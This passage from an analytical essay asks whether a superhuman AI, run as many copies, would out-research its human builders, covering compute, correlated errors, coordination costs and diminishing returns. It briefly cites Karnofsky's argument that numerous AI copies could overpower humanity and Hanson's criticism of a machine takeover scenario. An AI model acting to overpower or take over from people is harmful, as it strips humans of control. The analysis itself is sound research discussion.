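Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection over several generations in the laboratory, by turning cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm and combining them to make new embryos. They estimated that ten rounds could add at most 130 IQ points. That would make a child far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived if the effects of the genes kept adding up so far outside the normal range, though nobody knows whether they would. The child would still need twenty years or more to learn what her future colleagues already knew,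 and they would be adding to that knowledge meanwhile.

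## One machine run as many copies

So far the comparison has mostly been between a single machine and the team that built it. Good had reason to picture a single machine, given the prices he expected. But a company that has just trained an AI model already has the chips to run many copies of it at once. If one copy is not enough, the company can start a hundred thousand more.

Running the machine as many copies is the best reply to the objection about teams. Suppose that 400 engineers built the machine, and that it is better than each of them at that engineer's own job. If the company replaces each engineer with a copy, the 400 copies should do better work than the 400 engineers did. This reply doesn't depend on Good's missing premise, because it compares two teams of the same size. It does require enough copies to fill every job, and it assumes that a team gets better whenever each of its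 members does.

Solomonoff had the idea in 1985, with his ten thousand duplicates. The best-known recent version is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky was arguing that machines no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by sheer numbers, but his arithmetic applies equally to research. Starting from estimates by Cotra, he assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running it would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google.

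As Shulman pointed out in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, a company can copy software freely but has to pay for hardware.

*Counting AGIs* collects several other estimates. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calculated that the computers that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected perhaps 100 million human equivalents soon after AI could do any professional's job. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world might hold them back.

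### How many copies there would be

A model produces text one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of a word, and producing one takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token. In many large models, they are only a fraction of the total.

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters, and training takes 5×10²⁶ operations over 100 days. These are round numbers for illustration.

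1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the computers carry out about 5.8×10¹⁹ operations a second.
2. Each token takes 2 × 200 billion, or 4×10¹¹, operations.
3. The same computers can therefore produce about 145 million tokens a second.
4. If each copy produces 100 tokens a second, that is enough for 1.4 million copies.

The speed of 100 tokens a second is a choice. Davidson reached his figure for GPT-4 in the same way, but he allowed each copy only 10 tokens a second, and at that speed the computers in the example would run 14 million copies. The hardware limits the total number of tokens, which the owner can divide among many slow copies or fewer fast ones. The total also depends somewhat on that division. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems and hardware, notes that running more agents at once raises a system's total output but slows each agent down. Still, the owner would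 usually want faster copies where possible, because extra speed avoids the losses that λ describes for extra copies.

The figure of 1.4 million is too high because computers are less efficient at generating text than at training. During training, a chip processes many tokens at once. To generate text, it has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token, along with a record of what each copy has read so far, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. This is why *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by operations per second. If generation is a tenth as efficient as training, the company can run 140,000 copies.

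The copies also have to read. In Artificial Analysis's test coding sessions, an agent's average request contains about 27,000 input tokens, mostly accumulated history and tool output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens in one typical pattern of agent use. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. In practice, reading takes less computer time, because the model can read many tokens at once and the computers can store the results instead of going through the whole history again at every step, but it still adds to the total.

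At 100 tokens a second, a copy writes about 75 words a second, perhaps 30 times as fast as people talk, but it may not do the work of 30 people. Current models work on hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, many of which lead nowhere. If a copy writes 30 times as many words as a person would need for the same thought, it works at a person's pace. If the company also has the copies attempt every problem 100 times and keeps the best attempt, it needs 100 copies to do the work of one.

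| What the estimate allows for | Copies, or their equivalent |
|---|---|
| Generating text as efficiently as training | 1,400,000 |
| Generating text a tenth as efficiently | 140,000 |
| Also making 100 attempts at every problem | 1,400 |

The factors of 10 and 100 are guesses, and less generous ones could reduce the number to a few dozen. But 1,400 copies would outnumber most building teams. The copies also work 168 hours a week, which equals the hours of about 5,900 full-time employees.

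Estimates for the whole industry are much larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need to project how many of these chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. Running the best models of 2026 around the clock, those chips could supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. No single company will have all these chips, and any company needs some of its share for customers and experiments.

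Hardware is also getting better at running agents in particular. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. According to Nvidia figures reported by Wccftech, a GB300 chip runs 57.5 coding agents at once, while the older H200 runs 1.4. Nvidia is describing its own products, so these figures deserve some caution, but even a much smaller improvement would matter more than most of the refinements above.

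### A first result that is expensive to run

The calculation assumed that the first superhuman intellect needs about as much computing power to run as any other model of its size, but it might need far more. Companies can often get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts, so the first superhuman performance may come from using a very large amount of computing power on each problem. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing power. If a model needs 172 times as much to overtake the best people, its owner can run only about 800 copies at the superhuman level instead of 140,000. If it needs 10,000 times as much, the owner can run 14.

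Fourteen copies can't fill 400 seats, so they might still lose to the engineers as a team.

This situation probably wouldn't last long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price at which any AI system could reach a given score on five benchmarks. That price fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

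Prices fell fastest, 75-fold a year, when a level of performance was new. Two years later they were falling 4.7-fold a year. If running costs followed the same path, the company with 14 copies would have 400 after about nine months at the initial rate, or about 16 months at the average rate.

There are a few reasons to expect a longer wait. Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of only 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024 competition problems. Prices may also fall faster than costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors reach it. Part of the later fall in price would then come from a smaller profit margin, which doesn't let a company run any more copies.

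More importantly, the cheap system is often a different model from the expensive one, and somebody has to develop it. The model that answered science questions for four hundredths of a cent was GPT-5.6 Luna, not o3. If the first superhuman intellect is too expensive to copy, the existing team will do much of the work of making it cheaper, with some help from the machine.

### Whether copies make a good team

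Even with enough copies, the argument depends on better members making a better team, which is usually, but not always, true. Suppose that each of a company's code reviewers misses 10 per cent of serious mistakes, independently of the others, so that two reviewers together miss 1 per cent. A copy of the machine misses only 5 per cent. But all the copies learned from the same data in the same way, and 3 of those 5 percentage points are mistakes that every copy misses. At least 3 per cent of serious mistakes therefore get through however many copies check the code, compared with 1 per cent for two human reviewers.

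The same thing happens when a team pools its estimates. If N people make equally good estimates and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the average of all N is as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

people whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth five independent estimators, and another million copies would add almost nothing. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.05 are worth about 17. The copies can still win if each of them is accurate enough. In this case, their typical errors would have to be slightly more than half the size of the people's for the two teams to tie.

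Nobody has a reliable value of ρ for AI research, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built the models. Copies of a single model presumably make even more similar errors.

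Different models also produce similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river, and most of the others compared it to a weaver. A research team that needs a new idea would gain little from collecting more answers this similar.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that breakthroughs should come from groups of AI agents that think differently, not from one superintelligent agent. The argument relies partly on a model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). In the model, problem-solvers look for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver can jump ahead only by certain distances, such as 3, 7 or 11 places, and moves whenever a jump leads to a higher number. When one solver gets stuck, another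 with different jumps takes over from there. Hong and Page found that a varied team could beat a team of the best individual solvers, who tended to have similar jumps and so got stuck in the same places.

In Hong and Page's model, a million identical copies do no better than one, because they all get stuck at the same point. The model is very simple, though, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem Hong and Page drew from it is trivial. Real copies also aren't quite as uniform as the solvers in the model. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so two copies can take different routes through the same problem.

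Singer and Garzino Demo also give a historical example. For decades, most doctors believed that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research into a bacterial cause nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren produced good evidence that bacteria were to blame. If 10,000 copies of one machine had read the 1954 study and one had found it convincing, most of the others probably would have too.

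A company can make a group of copies more diverse by giving them different instructions and reading, training some of them further on different work, or bringing in other companies' models. It can also order a tenth of the copies to pursue a theory that the rest have rejected, which is easier than persuading people to spend their careers on it. Singer and Garzino Demo think that AI agents have fewer of the problems of working in groups than people do. But their case rests on theory and the history of science, not on experiments with copies, so we can't tell from it how much diversity these measures would restore.

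Even similar copies help a great deal when a computer can check their answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt real software repairs. It completed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250, using automatic tests to pick out the repairs that worked. Only one of the 250 copies has to get the answer right, because the tests identify it. On mathematics problems, where the model chose among its own answers by majority vote, the benefit of more attempts levelled off, because a mistake that most copies make wins the vote.

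Augmented humans can't be copied, so the first engineer with an implant would be on her own. But if surgeons fitted 400 engineers with the same implant, each would keep her own education, memories and opinions. They would share only the blind spots they already had in common and those the implant gave them. The argument about filling every seat is therefore stronger for them than for 400 copies of a machine, although recruiting and training them would take years.

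### What it costs to coordinate copies

Copies have some advantages over people as colleagues. An agent that needs help can start a new copy, which needs no training because it already knows everything the agent has learned so far. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that copy themselves in this way, give the copies different parts of a task and combine their results.

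The copies still have to tell each other what they find. If each of 10,000 copies wrote a report of 1,000 tokens and read everyone else's, they would have to read about 100 billion tokens in total, which would take the computers in the earlier example about 12 minutes. With 1.4 million copies, the reading would take more than five months. Each copy would also have to take in 1.4 billion tokens, far more than current models can consider at once. So a very large team of copies needs managers, summaries and departments, much as a company does, and a summary can leave out something a copy needs to know.

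In experiments, whether a team beats a single agent has depended heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim, Ken Gu, Chanwoo Park and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations, giving each the same token budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which every step depended on the one before, all the teams used up their budgets talking among themselves and did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

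In the same experiments, errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed the work. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of the tasks. This counts against the argument about copies, because a superhuman intellect would be very good at most tasks by itself. However, the experiments used small teams, 2025 models and tasks short enough for one agent to finish, so they can't show what happens on a project that would take a single agent years.

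Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in June 2025, in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent with several assistants did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on the company's internal test of research questions. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index. The assistants could look up different companies at the same time, while the single agent searched for them one by one and failed. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary conversation, and Anthropic found on a related test that the number of tokens explained most of the variation in performance. Some of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens rather than from working together.

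Copies can divide some of the work of building a better AI model, such as writing separate parts of a program or analysing separate experiments at the same time. But the choice of what to try next depends on the results of the last round of experiments, and many copies may choose no better than one.

### A society instead of a single mind

Besides recommending teams, Evans and colleagues think the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which one enormous mind keeps improving itself, is "almost certainly wrong". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then created institutions that could do things none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could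 keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy.

Evans and colleagues find something similar inside AI models. When reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work on a hard problem, they often write out a kind of argument between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Nobody directly trained them to do this, but training that rewarded only correct answers made it more common. When researchers deliberately encouraged it, the models became more accurate. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions.

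If they are right, there may never be a contest between a superhuman machine and the team that built it. Instead, the same team with many more agents in it would outperform today's team. Their history doesn't establish this, though. It shows that groups of people can achieve more than single people, but the primates and the scribes never had to compete with one mind far more capable than any of them. The finding about reasoning models also strengthens the case for a lone machine. If one copy can argue usefully with itself, it can already do something that people need colleagues for. However, all the voices come from the same weights, so they are more likely to catch an occasional mistake than one the model always makes.

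The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, objects in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups can be stupid together as well as intelligent together. He mentions the diminishing returns to academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with the size of the group. Perhaps collective intelligence and collective stupidity now cancel out. In that case, neither people nor the AI agents that inherited their knowledge can get much further.

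Holme doesn't claim to know this, and he would like researchers to find out before they go ahead. He also thinks they should stop arguing by analogy with human society, because future AI may not resemble it. That seems right, and it also counts against confident pessimism. For example, Hall's essay for the Foresight Institute predicts that AI will make knowledge grow along "exactly the same line" as a purely human future would have, only sooner. This would be surprising if a society of copies has different strengths and blind spots from a society of people.

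### Three mathematical projects

At least in mathematics, large teams of agents did not hit Holme's wall in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof, which a computer checked, shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

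The discovery was new, but people disagree about whose it was. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

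The dispute affects what the result shows about the agents, as well as who deserves the credit. If the agents found the method themselves, 10,000 copies did in four days what the world's mathematicians had failed to do in decades. If they started from Buckmaster and Alpöge's method, two people supplied the idea and the agents did an enormous amount of work to carry it out. That would still be impressive, but it would be evidence of how much agents add to people's work, not of what they can do without people.

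Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof on 20 November, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). Relying heavily on AI, the two people proved a stronger result than OpenAI's agents had, because the fluid blows up with no outside force. However, they had ten more weeks and could read the agents' published proof.

The other two projects formalised proofs that people had already found, which means rewriting them in enough detail for a computer to check every step. In September, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. Dozens of agents wrote the formal proof in 11 days under the direction of one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Kevin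 Buzzard of Imperial College London had started formalising the theorem in 2024 with five years of funding, and planned to take many results from the 1980s for granted.

On 26 October the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Many mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, formalised it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The best comparison with people is the work of Georges Gonthier and his colleagues, who took six years to formalise one early part of the classification, about 255 pages long, and finished in 2012.

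A few dozen agents with some human direction have been far faster at formalisation than teams of specialists. The agents had advantages that Gonthier's team lacked, including software and libraries of formal mathematics that people had improved for years. Formalisation also suits copies unusually well. A long proof divides into thousands of smaller statements that different agents can work on at the same time. The proof checker rejects every faulty step, even if all the agents would have accepted it, so shared blind spots can slow the work but can't make a finished proof wrong.

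An agent with an idea for a better AI model has no such checker, and usually has to train a model to test it.

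## Experiments, computing power and problems that get harder

A research team's output depends on computing power for experiments as well as on thought. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, More made the general point that a machine, however fast it thinks, still has to run its experiments and wait for the results.

Suppose a team spends a year on a project, six months thinking and six months waiting for experiments to finish. A machine that thinks a million times as fast as the team, but runs the same experiments on the same computers, would finish in six months and 16 seconds, only about twice as fast as the team.

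Yudkowsky guessed that waiting would matter much less than this. In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, he imagined AI researchers' brains running in a simulation at a thousand times normal speed. They could use computers but couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. He thought progress might then be 50 times as fast. He also guessed that giving ordinary researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress fivefold at most.

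If the sped-up researchers did the same work faster, they could get a 50-fold gain only if waiting had taken up about 2 per cent of their time. But Yudkowsky expected them to choose less ambitious experiments that finish sooner and use less computing power. He argued more generally that clever agents often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200.

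### How far thinking can replace computing power

A researcher can sometimes avoid an experiment by thinking harder. She might notice that old results already answer the question, or find a way to test the idea on a model a hundredth of the size. Economists describe trade-offs like this with a formula that contains the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), a measure of how easily one input can replace another:

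F = [γK^p + (1 − γ)L^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking, and γ (gamma) is the weight given to computing power, between 0 and 1. If we measure K and L in multiples of what the team has, K, L and F all equal 1 for the team.

When σ is 0.5, p is −1. With equal weights, the formula becomes

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

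which describes the project with six months of thinking and six months of waiting. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, 0.5/L shrinks to nothing and F approaches 2. When σ is 0.8, p is −¼, so L^p again shrinks to nothing, but F approaches 0.5^(−4), which is 16. It gets there slowly. A thousand times as much thinking gives only about eight times the output.

When σ is 1, economists use a related formula, K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling. If σ is greater than 1, thinking can replace computing power altogether.

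Yudkowsky's two guesses fit the formula if σ is about 0.88 and γ is about 0.32, which would put the ceiling at about 4,000 times the team's output. So someone can accept that experiments will eventually limit a fast thinker and still expect it to far exceed the team's output before then.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to measure σ for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They reasoned that when wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company trying to keep costs down will use more computing power per researcher, if it can. The elasticity, σ, is the size of that response, so if σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in relative wages leads to about 2 per cent more computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to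 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their basic estimate of σ was 2.58. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on it. Buyers do this when one input can easily replace another.

But a company that wants to improve its best model may have to test ideas on models nearly as large, and the best models had grown enormously. So Whitfill and Wu made another estimate, in which K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, presumably because they couldn't do without them. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is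 zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number is believable at the extremes. With equal weights and a σ of 2.58, a team with no computers would still do about a third as much AI research as before. With a σ of zero, thinking harder about which experiment to run would never help, although that is a large part of a researcher's job. The true value may also change as one input becomes scarce. Thinking could easily replace the first few experiments but not the last few. If so, the companies' past spending is a poor guide to a machine that does a thousand times as much thinking.

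The data have problems too. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, in every year. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their estimate based on such experiments could be badly wrong as a result. They took the ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis that concluded most of OpenAI's computing power that year went to experiments. If so, the company used more for experiments than for training. An error that was the same for every company and year would leave σ unchanged, but if the ratio rose or fell over the decade, both estimates could be off.

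When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, their basic estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A σ below 1 implies a ceiling on what thinking can achieve. With equal weights, that ceiling is about 325 times the team's output, so a machine could far outperform its makers before reaching it.

Researchers had not settled the matter by late 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold up AI progress, but leaves it out of its model. The model focuses instead on the limits of human labor, dividing research into tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets machines get more done with each chip and reduces the number of tasks that need people. As long as any of those tasks remain, making the machines more efficient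 has a limited effect. A machine that surpassed everyone at everything would remove the need for human labor, but it would still have to wait for its experiments.

### When the machine loses its lead

A shortage of computing power doesn't by itself favour the team. Unless σ is zero, more thinking always produces at least a little more research. So if both sides can run the same experiments, the one that thinks more stays ahead, though not in proportion to its extra thinking. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, a machine that does ten times as much thinking as the team gets 1.8 times as much research done.

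Unlike the team, however, the machine needs chips to think. Suppose both have the same number of chips. The team uses all of them for experiments, while the machine can use only what is left after running itself. The table shows the machine's output as a multiple of the team's, assuming the machine does ten times as much thinking. A value below 1 means the machine produces less than the team.

| σ | All chips left for experiments | Half left | A tenth left |
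|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

(Actual progress depends on F raised to the power λ. This changes the size of the lead but not which side has it, provided λ is the same for both.)

So if σ is 0.5, a machine that takes up half the chips produces less than its makers, even if it does ten times as much thinking as all of them together. Its owner could run less of it and leave more chips for experiments, but that isn't always enough. If the machine could do 20 times the team's thinking with every chip, the best division would give about 82 per cent of the chips to experiments. The machine would then do 3.7 times the team's thinking and produce 1.3 times the team's output. If it could do only five times the team's thinking with every chip, it would produce less than the team however its owner divided them. It would need to do about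 5.8 times the team's thinking with every chip to be able to match the team's output.

The owner can improve these odds, for example by spending the money that would have paid the team on more chips. If salaries made up half the team's budget, the machine would have twice as many chips. It could run on half of them and still have as many for experiments as the team had.

The machine might also learn more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu include a number, x, for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. They keep x constant, which assumes that machines are no better at this than people. But a superhuman intellect might learn as much from tests at a ten-thousandth of full size. It could then match the team's experiments with a tenth of the team's chips. This is probably the best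 reason to doubt that a shortage of computing power would affect both sides equally, since the machine is better than every member of the team at choosing and interpreting experiments.

Extrapolation would not help with experiments that involve the outside world. If the engineers want the next model to be good at running a shop, they may have to wait for customers to visit one, and the machine would have to wait just as long.

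An augmented human's brain doesn't use the company's chips, so she never has to choose between thinking and experimenting. She would wait as long as her colleagues for results, which would narrow any lead she had over them but wouldn't put her behind.

### Hall's accountant

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, Hall argues that an AI equal to one person would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year than to work on improving itself. Hall supposes that about 30,000 people work in cognitive science and that together they improve their models of intelligence about as fast as Moore's law improves hardware. Each person then contributes an improvement of about 0.002 percent a year. At that rate, the AI would need roughly 35,000 years to double its own ability.

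Hall (2007) had reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Self-improving AI*. He argued that self-improvement could not continue without limit until there was a community of machines, each as good as a research scientist. Individuals get stuck in their habits of thought, he pointed out, while a community can try many approaches and keep the one that works. He therefore expected any rapid rise in machine intelligence to be slower.

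The argument about the accountant depends on there being only one machine. If a single machine spends a year making its software 1 per cent more efficient, its owner gains a hundredth of an accountant. If the owner has enough chips for 140,000 copies, the same improvement makes room for another 1,400. The gain from self-improvement grows with the number of copies, so a large AI company has much more reason to use its machines for AI research than Hall's lone accountant has to work on itself. The company still gives up whatever customers would have paid to use those chips.

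### Why research gets harder

A field can also slow down because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists track this with research productivity, the progress a field makes for a given amount of research effort. Bloom and his colleagues found that it had fallen in many parts of the economy. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites their finding that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law only because the industry spent far more on labour and equipment.

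Thorstad also gives examples from other fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved by the American regulator in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool, and those that remain are deeper and shrewder. A machine might avoid one cause of declining research productivity, Jones's burden of knowledge. But Thorstad thinks the main cause is that the problems themselves get harder, which would affect any researcher. Even a slow decline adds up over many rounds of self-improvement.

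This is a reasonable objection to an intelligence explosion, but it has little bearing on whether the machine outperforms the team. If the next discovery is ten times as hard as the last, it is ten times as hard for both. Thorstad argues against the view that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he could be right about that even if the first superhuman intellect is far better at research than its makers.

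Thorstad also doubts that better hardware brings proportionate gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are usually rated on the Elo scale, where each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a player whose rating rises linearly is improving those odds exponentially.

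Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single case from the early years of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He says it therefore can't show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If so, even a machine more intelligent than all its makers might be a disappointing designer.

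### Hanson's case against a runaway machine

Hanson made similar arguments in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He observed that schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each extra year of schooling eventually adds less to what a student can do. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law hadn't sped up, because the chips they designed had become more complicated. He also pointed out that a single rise in intelligence should produce a single jump in output, but not necessarily faster growth from then on.

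Hanson returned to the subject in 2008, in a post that opens his published debate with Yudkowsky. Many companies make tools that help other companies make better tools, and sometimes a group of tools improves very quickly because each helps with the next. He wrote that these "favorable storms" usually run out quickly.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces 15 arguments from Hanson's book about a future economy of simulated brains, several of which bear on a clever machine's advantage over a team. Hanson says that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work, and that better algorithms seem to depend on better hardware. If he is right, cleverness alone would give the machine a smaller lead than Good's argument suggests. A reader objected that the works Hanson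 cites support him less strongly than his wording implies, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Hanson also argues against a more extreme claim than that a machine would outperform its makers. In the scenario he criticizes, a small team's AI becomes better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, within days or months, and then takes over. He compares this to a comic book plot. A machine could easily outperform a few hundred engineers without coming close to outperforming the rest of the world.

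### What the estimates for software imply

Growth can accelerate even as research productivity falls, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that thinking is the only input that matters, and that doubling the quality of the software lets the same chips run twice as many copies. In the economists' formula from the discussion of λ, the growth rate of technology is proportional to S^λ × A^(−β), where S is now the number of copies and A the quality of the software. Since S doubles whenever A does, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. With a λ of 0.75, for example, each doubling makes growth 19 per cent faster if β is 0.5 and 16 per cent slower if β is 1.

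The ratio λ/β, which is the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort, was about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole, far below the 1 that acceleration requires. It was much higher for chips, which Thorstad uses as an example of diminishing returns. If chип density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, which gives a ratio of about 5. If each doubling in density had also doubled the effort going into chip design, the industry would have sped up dramatically despite its falling productivity, but this didn't happen because chips couldn't do the engineers' thinking.

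*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, made this comparison for AI software and found that the software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. In its model, AI systems that fully automated AI research would therefore keep speeding up their own progress, and might produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even on a fixed stock of computers. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), whose work Whitfill and Wu cite, also found that the returns to research might be high enough for this acceleration, but their evidence was mixed and varied by field.

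Any such estimate for AI has to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of more computing power, because companies were also buying far more chips for experiments. Suppose that software becomes three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers doubles. The ratio is then 1.58, well above 1. If the extra chips caused half of the growth in efficiency, the ratio falls to 0.79, and progress would slow down once the supply of chips stopped growing. Hanson's remark about algorithms and hardware would then be important, because much of the progress that seems to come from cleverness would really have come from computing power.

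Whitfill and Wu show that if the stock of chips is fixed, the condition for sustained acceleration also depends on σ. If σ is greater than 1, acceleration still requires only that λ exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, λ(1 − γ) must exceed β, so with equal weights λ/β must be greater than 2. If σ is less than 1, the contribution of thinking eventually reaches a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that research gets easier as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If it were true, a human team of constant size would set off an explosion without the machine. A σ just below 1 would still allow a long burst of rapid progress before the ceiling took effect.

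### Outperforming the team without an explosion

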